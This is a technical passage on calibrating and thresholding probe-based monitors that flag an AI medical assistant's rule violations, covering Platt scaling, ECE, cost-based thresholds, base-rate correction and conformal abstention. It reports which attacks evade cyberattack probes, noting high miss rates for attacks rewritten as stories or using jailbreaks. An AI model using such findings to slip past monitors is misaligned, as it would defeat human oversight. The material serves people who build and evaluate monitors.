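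That flexibility requires more data. With only about 100 calibration texts per condition, Mishra and colleagues reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.234 using isotonic regression and to 0.135 using Platt scaling. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, fitted its isotonic maps on 12,000 and 15,000 examples.

When violations are rare, the precision of the calibrated probabilities depends more on the number of violations in the sample than on the sample's total size. A random sample of 2,000 of the medical assistant's responses contains only about ten violations. Even if the slope is correct, this leaves the overall odds uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction, so a true probability of 10% could be estimated as about 6% to 17%. With 100 violations, the range is about 8% to 12%. An operator with ten violations should therefore prefer Platt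 scaling to the more flexible methods and still treat its probabilities as rough.

### Platt scaling by hand

Suppose the calibration set has 14 responses, seven of them violations, and the probe gives only three different raw scores.

| Raw score | Responses | Violations | Observed share | Sigmoid of raw score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
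| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of a violation are as + b. The observed odds at the three scores are 1 to 4, 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, and their natural logarithms are −1.386, 0 and 1.386. The log-odds therefore rise by 2.773 while the raw score rises by 8, which gives a slope of a = 0.347. At a score of 2 the log-odds are zero, so 0.347 × 2 + b = 0 and b = −0.693. The fitted map is

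p = σ(0.347s − 0.693)

Two more points of raw score double the odds of a violation. The unadjusted sigmoid multiplies them by 7.4.

To check that this is the best fit, let y be 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant response. The log loss is lowest when two sums over all the cases are zero:

Σ (y − p) = 0 and Σ s(y − p) = 0

The fitted probabilities predict one, two and four violations at the three scores, matching the actual counts, so both sums are zero. The fit is easy to find here because the log-odds of the invented frequencies lie exactly on a straight line. The log-odds of real frequencies rarely do, so a computer solves the two equations by successive approximation.

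Temperature scaling sets p = σ(s/T), so T only has to satisfy the second equation, which gives T = 3.88. This makes the scores less extreme, but a score of 2 still maps to 63%, even though only half of the responses with that score are violations. No value of T can bring a positive score down to 50%.

Half of these 14 responses are violations, compared with 0.5% of the medical assistant's traffic, so the probabilities would also need correcting for the base rate before use.

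### Cross-fitting

A calibration map looks better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. Reserving a separate test set avoids this but uses up scarce labels. Cross-fitting lets the same labelled cases be used for both fitting and testing.

The operator divides the calibration set into, say, ten parts. Each group of related responses has to stay in one part. The operator fits the map on nine parts, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Every case then has a probability from a map fitted without that case's label, and the operator can compare these probabilities with the labels. The operator then fits the map for deployment on all ten parts.

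When labels are especially scarce, cross-fitting can include the probe. The operator trains a probe on nine of ten parts of the data, scores the tenth, and repeats this until every case has a score from a probe that did not train on it. The operator then fits one Platt map to all these scores and trains the final probe on all the cases. This assumes the final probe's scores have about the same scale as those of the ten partial probes. When the classes are separable, that scale can depend on the amount of data and on when training stops, so the final probe and the map need to be checked together on fresh cases.

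Alves and Vermeersch used ten-part cross-fitting on 10,705 answers. Platt scaling reduced their probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its AUROC at 0.88.

### What rescaling cannot change

Temperature scaling never changes a decision made at a probability of 0.5. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive, and dividing a score s by a positive temperature T doesn't change its sign, so σ(s/T) > 0.5 exactly when σ(s) > 0.5. Mattei and Loureiro also prove the converse, that temperature scaling is the only map linear in the raw scores with this property. Platt scaling moves the 0.5 threshold to s = −b/a, which is 2 in the worked example.

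Dividing the raw score s by a temperature T changes decisions at cutoffs other than 50%. The system flags a response when σ(s/T) > t, which is equivalent to s > T ln(t/(1 − t)). With T = 3.88, a 10% cutoff corresponds to a raw score of −8.5, compared with −2.2 without scaling, so the system flags many more responses.

Any strictly increasing map g, including temperature scaling and any Platt map with a positive slope, leaves AUROC unchanged. If two cases have scores s₁ > s₂, then g(s₁) > g(s₂), and equal scores stay equal. AUROC depends only on these comparisons between scores.

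A threshold chosen by rank also gives the same decisions after rescaling. Suppose the operator sets the threshold τ at the tenth-highest score among the compliant calibration cases and flags anything above it. After rescaling, the tenth-highest value is g(τ), so the operator flags a new case with score s if g(s) > g(τ), which is true exactly when s > τ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets its thresholds at a ranked calibration score, so Platt scaling would not change any of its alarms.

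In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task, so rescaling never changed which cases passed a threshold. A negative slope would reverse the order of the cases, and usually means that someone mixed up the labels or that the score is useless.

In practice, the result can fail in several ways:

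- Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing. Its flat steps turn different scores into ties, and a threshold can't separate cases on the same step.
- Computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid of any score above about 17 is exactly 1, so an operator with extreme scores should set a ranked threshold on the raw values.
- Some software places a quantile between two neighbouring scores by interpolation, and a curved map can shift it slightly within that gap.
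- Fitting a separate map for each topic or language can change the order of cases from different groups.

An operator with one fixed probe who wants to flag the highest-scoring 1% of compliant responses gains nothing from calibration. Calibration matters when the operator uses the probability itself, for instance to act whenever the expected harm from a violation exceeds the burden of an alarm. The operator also needs calibrated odds to correct for a change in the base rate.

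Calibration also helps when combining scores from different detectors. The whitening detector's distance is typically about 3.9 for a compliant response, while a linear probe might give the same response a log-odds score of −3. Averaging the two would make little sense, but calibrating each one first puts them on a common scale. Even then, adding their log-odds would double-count any evidence the detectors share.

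*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu et al., 2026) uses a calibrated probability to choose between two responses to a suspicious plan. Its monitor checks an AI agent's proposed steps before the agent runs them. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the monitor blocks it when the estimated risk is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. Changing the threshold affected how often the monitor chose the right intervention, but it had almost no effect on which plans the monitor stopped, because the written rules largely determined that.

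### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the simplest test. The operator groups test cases by predicted probability of violation, for example into ten bins from 0–10% to 90–100%, and plots the share of actual violations in each bin against the average prediction. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it mean that the probe's predictions are too high. The diagram should also show the number of cases in each bin, since the share in a bin with only three cases can be far from the true rate by chance.

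The ECE summarises the diagram in one number. If bin m contains n_m of the n cases, with an average prediction p̄_m and an observed share of violations o_m, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |o_m − p̄_m|

In the worked example, with each raw score in its own bin, the unadjusted sigmoid has an ECE of (5 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.38 + 5 × 0.20) / 14, or about 0.21.

The ECE depends on how the responses are binned. If all 14 go into one bin, it falls to 0.15, because the probe's underestimate at a score of −2 partly cancels its overestimates elsewhere. Many narrow bins inflate the ECE, because each bin contains few cases, its observed share varies by chance, and the absolute value counts every chance deviation as an error. For perfectly calibrated predictions on n test cases, spread evenly over M bins, chance alone produces an ECE of roughly 0.31 × √(M/n). With ten bins, that is about 0.10 for 100 test cases and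 0.01 for 10,000.

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Both measures are lowest on average when the predictions equal the true probabilities, and both also improve when the predictions distinguish better between cases. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes more severely, and it becomes infinite if any violation receives a predicted probability of exactly 0, which isotonic regression can produce.

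| Measure | Sigmoid of raw score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | 50% for every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.243 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.250 |
| Log loss | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The constant prediction and Platt scaling do equally well on ECE but differ clearly on the other two measures. The unadjusted probabilities have a worse log loss than an uninformative prediction, even though the probe ranks the responses fairly well.

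The Brier score can be divided into three parts, up to small differences within bins:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted and observed shares, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the observed shares in the bins are from the base rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no classifier can change it. For the unadjusted sigmoid in the example, reliability is 0.058, resolution is 0.064 and uncertainty is 0.250. Platt scaling reduces the reliability term to zero and doesn't change the other two.

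Alves and Vermeersch used this division to explain why a low ECE can be misleading. They asked the language model to state its confidence while answering. These stated confidences had an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for the uncalibrated probe, but they took only eight different values and had a resolution of 0.012, compared with 0.064 for the probe. After Platt scaling, every method had an ECE of 0.02 or less. The probe's Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, while that of the stated confidences stayed at 0.15, so an operator who had picked the method with the lowest initial ECE would have rejected the best one.

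The calibration slope and intercept describe the direction of an error. To find them, the operator fits a logistic regression to the test cases, with the log-odds of the predicted probability as its only input. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions vary too much, and a slope above 1 means they vary too little. David Cox proposed a test of this kind in 1958, and Mattei and Loureiro describe it as the apparent origin of temperature scaling. For the unadjusted sigmoid in the example, the slope is 0.347 and the intercept is −0.693, the same as in the Platt map, because the two procedures fit the same equation. Calculating the slope and intercept on new data shows whether an existing map still works.

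### Measurements on real models

Few studies report how well calibrated probes are, and the ones below predict properties other than compliance with a rule.

| Classifier | Reads hidden states | Test cases | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Alves and Vermeersch | Yes | 10,705 | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| Correct medical answers, Mishra and colleagues | Yes | About 100 per condition | 0.341 | 0.135 |
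| Shortcuts in physics, *Confidence Without Cause* | Yes | 135 | 0.104 | Not reported |
| Shortcuts in physics, combined monitor, *Confidence Without Cause* | Yes, with nine other features | 135 | 0.171 | Not reported |
| Unsafe agent plans, Hossain and colleagues | No | 128 | 0.085 | 0.013 |

Alves and Vermeersch provide the strongest evidence that Platt scaling works on a linear probe, because their test set was large enough to measure a small error. But they tested only one small model, and about 98% of the answers were to questions from a single reading-comprehension dataset. The calibration and test answers also came from the same source, which is the most favourable case.

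Mishra and colleagues conclude that calibration is necessary but incomplete, since 15 of their 16 combinations of model and writing style still had an ECE above 0.05 after Platt scaling. Their test sets were too small to show that it is incomplete. With about 100 cases and ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities could easily have an ECE near 0.10. The improvement from an ECE of 0.341 is much too large to be chance, but how much real error remained is unclear. A more serious problem is that the best cutoff for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles, so a calibration map fitted to one style may fail on another.

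In *Confidence Without Cause*, the combined monitor had the best AUROC but the worst ECE. Its Brier score was also worse than that of the monitor that used hidden states alone (0.224 against 0.204). At a threshold that flagged 10% of the negative cases, both monitors missed 71.4% of the positives, so the higher AUROC did not help there. The sample was again small. With 135 cases and ten bins, chance could produce an ECE of about 0.085, and a separate run of the hidden-state monitor gave an ECE of 0.093 instead of 0.104. The combined monitor's ECE of 0.171 is harder to attribute to chance.

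Hossain and colleagues report that Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.085 to 0.013, but this is weak evidence about probes. Their classifier uses nine features of an agent's plan, such as the number of steps and whether any of them is irreversible, rather than activations. They fitted the Platt map on 60 cases and tested it on 128, all generated from nine templates, so the test plans probably resembled the calibration plans closely. They write that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE, but their table lists 0.012 for isotonic regression. The difference is meaningless at this sample size, since changing one label can move the ECE by almost 0.008.

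Two of their other figures are hard to reconcile. At a cutoff of 0.70, the calibrated score alone missed 64 of the 103 unsafe test plans. Each missed plan had a probability below 0.70, so it adds more than 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. These misses alone would put the Brier score above 0.045, but the reported score is 0.041. The two calculations may have used different labels or different versions of the score.

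### Errors in the tail

When violations are rare, almost all responses have probabilities near zero, and these responses dominate any average. A probe that assigned a probability of 0% to all of the medical assistant's responses would have an ECE of only 0.005.

A probe can have a low ECE even when its high probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 of a day's 100,000 responses a 90% probability of being violations, but only 350 of them are. It gives the other 99,000 a probability of 0.15%, which is almost exactly right, since 150 of those are violations. The ECE is 0.01 × |0.35 − 0.90|, or 0.0055. An operator who withheld the 1,000 responses would expect 100 mistakes and make 650. Recalibration would change the 90% to 35%.

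| Measure | 0.5% for every response | 90% for the suspicious 1,000 | 35% for the suspicious 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0055 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0050 | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| Log loss | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

The Brier score shows the problem only when compared with the constant prediction's score, because all the values are small. Log loss is lower for the overconfident probe than for the constant prediction. The loss is 5.3 for a violation given a 0.5% probability but only 2.3 for a compliant response given a 90% probability of violation, so the violations the probe found lower its total loss by more than its false alarms raise it. Both measures improve after recalibration, so comparing a probe's scores before and after is more informative than judging a single value.

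Rescaling corrects the average probability at a given score, but it can't separate cases that share the score. The hidden-state monitor in *Confidence Without Cause* gave a score of 0.998 to a group of physics problems on which the model was not sensitive to shortcuts. They had the same form as problems that misled the model, but lacked the close match between numbers that usually misled it. Platt scaling could lower the 0.998 only by also lowering the probability of true positives with the same score.

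The operator should also test calibration around the probability at which the system will act. A reliability diagram with bins at 0.1%, 1% and 10% shows more of the relevant range than one with ten bins of equal width. If the system will act at 10%, the operator can label 200 randomly chosen responses with probabilities between 5% and 20%, ideally ones not used to fit the calibration map. If their average prediction is 10% and the probabilities are well calibrated, about 20 should be violations, and the count will usually fall between 12 and 28. Finding 35 would mean that the probabilities near the threshold are too low, even if the overall ECE is 0.001.

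## Choosing a threshold from costs and base rates

Once the probe's probabilities are accurate in the range where the system might act, the operator can set a threshold by weighing the harm of a missed violation against the harm of a false alarm.

### The cost-minimising threshold

Suppose that a false alarm costs c_FA, a missed violation costs c_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a response has probability p of being a violation, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, because the alarm is a mistake only if the response is compliant. Letting the response through has an expected cost of p × c_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

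p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_FA

and solving for p gives the rule

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the standard account of this rule for machine learning. The costs need not be monetary, and only their ratio affects the threshold. If the operator of the medical assistant thinks that letting a dose recommendation through is 50 times as bad as withholding a compliant answer, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2.0%. Of the responses that score exactly at that threshold, 50 of every 51 are compliant. One way to find the ratio is to ask the operator how many good answers they would withhold to stop one bad one.

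Correct decisions often cost something too. In that case, c_FA is the extra cost of flagging a compliant response instead of letting it through, and c_miss is the extra cost of letting a violation through instead of flagging it. Suppose a human review costs $2 whatever the reviewer finds, and an unreviewed violation costs $102. Then c_FA is $2 and c_miss is $102 − $2 = $100, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 100), again about 2.0%.

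Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. A public dataset of German loan applicants came with a table in which refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The table still gives the right threshold, because the difference in cost between approving and refusing is correct for each type of customer. But it gives the wrong totals, so an operator who used such a table to decide whether a monitor was worth its price could reach the wrong answer.

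Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves the transaction, it loses the full amount when the transaction is fraudulent and earns 2% of it when the transaction is legitimate. The bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 transaction if it is above 3.8%. The medical assistant's operator could likewise use a lower threshold when the patient is a small child.

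The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere for the rule to work. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a classifier calibrated only at the threshold can still support the best decisions there. With a threshold of 2.0%, for example, the system should flag a response given a 60% chance of being a violation even if the true chance is 40%.

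### Correcting for the base rate

The 2.0% threshold applies to the probability of a violation in live traffic. Because violations are rare there, operators often calibrate the classifier on a dataset with a much larger share of violations, which makes its probabilities too high for live traffic.

Let π be the base rate in the calibration set. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a response with score s is a violation are

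p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × P(s | violation) / P(s | compliant)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how often violations and compliant responses get that score. If each class looks the same in live traffic as in the calibration set, the likelihood ratio is also the same. The operator can therefore divide the odds by the old base-rate odds and multiply them by the new ones. Writing logit(p) for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and using π′ and p′ for the live values,

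logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

Suppose a probe calibrated on a balanced set gives a response a probability of 0.90, or log-odds of 2.20. The balanced base rate has log-odds of 0, and a 0.5% base rate has log-odds of −5.29. Correcting for this difference lowers the response's log-odds to −3.10, which is a probability of 4.3%. This is above the 2.0% threshold, so the system should flag the response.

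The operator can also leave the probabilities unchanged and convert the threshold to the balanced scale. Odds of 1 to 50 in live traffic correspond to odds of 199 to 50 on the balanced set, or a probability of 0.80. If violations double to 1% of traffic, the threshold on that scale falls to 0.66. An operator who left it at 0.80 would then act only on responses with more than a 3.9% chance of being violations, as if a miss were 25 times as bad as a false alarm rather than 50.

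| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold in live traffic | On the balanced scale, 0.5% base rate | On the balanced scale, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 199 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The correction needs the base rate that the fitted probabilities reflect, which is 50% if the engineers weighted the two classes equally during fitting, whatever the actual counts. It also assumes that each class has the same distribution of scores in the calibration set and in live traffic. A calibration set of contrast pairs would violate this assumption, because every compliant answer in it responds to a question about doses, while most compliant answers in live traffic are about something else and probably get lower scores. If they do, a high score is stronger evidence of a violation in live traffic than in the calibration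 set, and the corrected probabilities for high scores will be too low.

An operator who doesn't know the live base rate can estimate it by labeling a pilot sample. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds a constant to every case's log-odds so that the average corrected probability equals the share of positives in the pilot. It then uses separate cases to set thresholds and to test them. If the medical assistant's operator finds ten violations in a pilot of 2,000 responses, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.24% to 0.92%. The balanced-scale threshold would be 0.89 at the lower rate and 0.68 at the higher one.

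Some teams change the training data instead of the threshold. Elkan proved that, in principle, keeping only one in 50 of the compliant training examples makes a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 act as if its threshold were 2.0%. He recommends training on the original data and applying the cost rule to the resulting probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on some learning methods. Rebalancing also discards information, and the operator must retrain the probe whenever the costs change.

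### Minimising measured cost instead

The operator can skip the formula, try every threshold on a labelled validation set and keep the cheapest. If π is now the base rate in live traffic, the average cost per response is

(1 − π) × c_FA × false-alarm rate + π × c_miss × (1 − detection rate)

This method works with uncalibrated scores, such as a raw log-odds score or the whitening detector's distance, but it requires the live base rate. An operator who added up the costs on a balanced validation set without adjusting for that rate would choose a threshold near 0.02 on the balanced scale instead of 0.80, and the system would flag responses with a 0.01% chance of being violations.

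With unlimited data from the same traffic, both routes lead to the same threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that picking the best threshold for a poorly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it and then applying the cost rule. In practice, the two routes fail in different ways.

In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling (2006) compared the threshold from the cost formula with the threshold that had the lowest measured cost in cross-validation. They used twelve small datasets and mostly bagged decision trees. The cross-validated threshold did better on nine datasets and tied on one. When several thresholds tied for the lowest cost, they chose the one whose neighbouring thresholds also had low costs. However, they applied the formula to the trees' probabilities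 without recalibrating them, so the result mainly shows that the formula is unreliable with uncalibrated probabilities.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) found a similar weakness. Thresholds chosen on calibration data lowered the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. But in seven tests of prompted language models, a fixed break-even rule deferred every ticket because the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This avoided routing errors but made the classifier useless, since it routed no tickets automatically.

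Choosing a threshold by measured cost works less well when the base rate changes. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested 24 two-class medical imaging tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. Cutoffs tuned on balanced development data did not carry over to data with different class frequencies. Correcting the probabilities for the new base rate and then applying the cost rule worked at every imbalance they tried, and it reduced the expected cost by an average of 25% compared with uncorrected probabilities. The test favoured the correction because they created each shift by resampling the same images, which kept the appearance of each class the same. The largest imbalance was also only 10 to 1, compared with 199 to 1 for the medical assistant.

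The threshold with the lowest measured cost also depends heavily on chance when the sample contains few violations. Lowering a threshold reduces the measured cost only if it catches another violation, so the threshold with the lowest cost is always at the score of one of the sampled violations or above them all. With ten violations, the operator is in effect choosing among eleven thresholds.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), using data from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. They repeatedly drew samples and, for each one, chose the cutoff with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The best cutoff for the whole group was 8 points. In samples of 100 people, with about ten cases of depression each, the chosen cutoff ranged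 from 2 to 21, and the detection rate measured on the same sample was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points. In samples of 1,000, the cutoff ranged from 5 to 11 and the detection rate was too high by 1.8 percentage points. Rachmil and colleagues set each whitening threshold using only about 20 examples, so chance probably affected those thresholds a great deal.

A tuned threshold is also specific to one version of a classifier. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) kept using a threshold of 0.23, which suited a model's original predictions, after further training had changed those predictions. False rejections rose from 1.7% to about 13%. Retuning the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the resulting loss.

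Setting the threshold by the formula is safer than choosing the one with the lowest measured cost when the base rate or the costs are likely to change, when costs differ between responses, or when there are only a few violations to learn from. The operator still needs to check that the probabilities near the threshold are about right. If they aren't, and the operator has perhaps a hundred or more violations from the traffic the system will face, choosing by measured cost is safer. An operator with that much data can also set the threshold by the formula and compare its measured cost with that of nearby thresholds on held-out cases. If a different threshold has a much lower cost, the calibration is probably wrong.

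### The weighted errors behind Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a version of the measured-cost method for their cyberattack probes. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on their validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They reason that attacks are very rare, that the system should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, and that an occasional false alarm on a harmless security question is acceptable.

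These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate, but a rate of 1% covers far more prompts among ordinary traffic than among attacks. If 0.5% of prompts were attacks and the rest were ordinary, this weighting would make one missed attack about 20 times as bad as one false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a miss would be about 1,000 times as bad. A false alarm would be worse than a miss only if attacks made up more than about 9% of traffic.

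The weight of 2 did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained no look-alike questions. It affected only the overall test error that Kramár and colleagues used to compare classifiers.

An earlier version of the rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight because too many attacks got through. The table shows the results for their selected probe design with each weight.

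| Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| False alarms on short look-alike questions | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| False alarms on multi-turn look-alikes | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Missed long attacks | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 26.3% | 39.4% |
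| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% |

With the lower weight, the probe raised about a third as many false alarms on ordinary prompts but missed roughly twice as many short attacks and three times as many long ones. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because Kramár and colleagues also used the weighted error to choose which trained version of each probe to keep. The two columns may therefore describe different versions.

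Early in the project, an automated search for better probe designs used yet another weighting. It multiplied false alarms on ordinary short prompts by 200 and missed attacks by 4, then scored each design by its largest weighted error instead of the average, so that good results elsewhere couldn't make up for a serious weakness. Most operators will also have to revise their weights after seeing the results they produce on the validation data.

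### Costs hidden in default thresholds

An operator who accepts a default threshold is still judging how bad misses are relative to false alarms. Flagging a response when its probability exceeds 0.5 is optimal only if the two errors are equally bad. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, also weights them equally. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated such classifiers reported accuracy.

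This assumption leads to odd conclusions when violations are rare. The probe described earlier, which catches 70% of the medical assistant's violations with a 1% false-alarm rate, classifies 98.9% of responses correctly, while a system that never raises an alarm classifies 99.5% correctly.

Another common default, which Rachmil and colleagues used for their whitening method, maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, a difference known as Youden's J. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen text for language models, also calls the threshold with the highest J "optimal". Maximising J is the same as minimising the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, so both rates have equal weight. In the formula for average cost, the two rates have equal weight when

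c_miss / c_FA = (1 − π) / π

At a 0.5% base rate this ratio is 199, so maximizing J weights one miss as heavily as 199 false alarms. With calibrated probabilities, the resulting threshold equals the base rate, so the system flags every response that is more likely than average to be a violation.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that the relative error costs implied by J change with the population even when the decision-maker's priorities don't. On DynaBench, where about half of the dialogues contain violations, maximizing J weights misses and false alarms almost equally. On the medical assistant's traffic, the same threshold implies that a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, and that ratio would drop to 99 to 1 if the violation rate doubled. An operator who considers a miss 50 times as bad would get far too many false alarms at this threshold.

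Smits still sees a use for J in screening for a rare disease, where a positive result may only send someone to a doctor and a threshold that catches most cases can make sense. By the same reasoning, J might suit a probe whose alarms only trigger a quick automatic check. If an alarm withholds an answer from a patient, the operator needs a better reason for accepting a 199-to-1 ratio.

A small change makes the costs explicit. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalised Youden index, which multiplies the specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) by

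R = (c_FA / c_miss) × (1 − π) / π

before adding the detection rate. For the medical assistant, with misses 50 times as bad as false alarms, R is about 4. Accepting one more percentage point of false alarms is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least four points. Ordinary J would accept that extra point of false alarms for a gain of just over one point in detection.

The same calculation helps explain why the best monitor can change with the base rate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) modelled a system that drafts replies to customers, where each missed error cost $50 and each false alarm cost $0.42. When 2% of the drafts contained errors, R was about 0.41, and the cheapest option was a single activation feature with a high threshold. When 20% contained errors, R fell to about 0.03, and flagging a draft if either that feature or a noisier rule of thumb raised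 an alarm was cheaper.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* also uses a "pessimistic" threshold, equal to the lowest score of any known harmful example. This threshold misses none of the known cases, but using it implies that no number of false alarms could outweigh one miss. It also depends on a single example, so one harmless text mislabelled as harmful could lower it far too much.

### When people disagree about the costs

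The medical assistant's safety team may consider a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm, while the patient experience team considers it only 10 times as bad. They can first check whether this disagreement changes which threshold they would choose. The table compares three hypothetical thresholds for one probe over a day's traffic, with the harm from errors expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

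| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 50 | Cost if a miss = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.1% | 40% | 3,100 | 15,100 | 60,100 |
| Middle | 1% | 70% | 2,495 | 8,495 | 30,995 |
| Loose | 5% | 85% | 5,725 | 8,725 | 19,975 |
| No alarms | 0% | 0% | 5,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

The middle threshold has the lowest cost for any ratio between about 6 and 53, so people who disagree over whether the ratio is 10 or 50 can still agree on the threshold. The loose threshold is clearly better if the safety team is right that the ratio is 200, but at a ratio of 10 it costs more than having no monitor. The teams therefore only need to discuss whether the ratio is above or below 53, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

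The range of cost ratios also determines where the probabilities have to be accurate. Ratios from 10 to 100 correspond to thresholds from 9.1% down to 1.0%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show that the Brier score equals the expected cost averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so about 92% of the weight would fall on thresholds this operator would never use. They propose versions of the Brier score and the log loss that average only over a plausible range.

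If the teams can't agree even on a range, they can set a false-alarm budget and accept whatever detection rate the probe achieves within it. A budget is easy to explain and check, and it can reflect a real limit, such as how many flagged responses the reviewers can read in a day. Choosing one still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A team that chose the 1% budget in the table over the other two options would be acting as if a miss were between 6 and 53 times as bad.

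A false-alarm budget doesn't ensure that the monitor catches enough violations, so the operator should also set a minimum detection rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* required at least 80% detection at false-alarm budgets of both 5% and 10%. In one test, a monitor that combined activations with visible information had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of positive cases at the 5% budget and 74% at the 10% budget. In another, a less cautious threshold for an activation monitor reached 81% detection, but its false-alarm rate was 11.4%, above the 10% budget.

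## Using conformal prediction to decide when to abstain

A single threshold forces a decision on every response, including those the probe can barely classify. The operator of the medical assistant could instead act automatically on clear cases and send the rest to a human reviewer. Conformal prediction is one way to decide which cases are clear. It gives each response a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with at least the probability the operator chooses, such as 95%. This probability is called coverage, and α is the corresponding error rate, here 5%.

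### From scores to sets of labels

The most common version, split conformal prediction, leaves the probe unchanged and needs only a calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe the general procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. For the labels "compliant" and "violation", the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits a response. If the probe gives a response the probability p of being a violation, a simple choice is 1 − p for the label "violation" and p for the label "compliant".
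2. Compute the nonconformity score of the correct label for each of the n calibration cases, and sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Find the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the quantile q. If k is larger than n, no such score exists and every set has to contain both labels.
4. For a new response, include every label whose nonconformity score is at most q.

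For example, with 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th-lowest score. The table shows the resulting sets for q = 0.6 and q = 0.3.

| Set | If q = 0.6 | If q = 0.3 | Natural action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | p below 0.4 | p up to 0.3 | Release the response |
| Violation only | p above 0.6 | p of 0.7 or more | Withhold it |
| Both labels | p from 0.4 to 0.6 | Never | Abstain and review |
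| Neither label | Never | p between 0.3 and 0.7 | Abstain and review |

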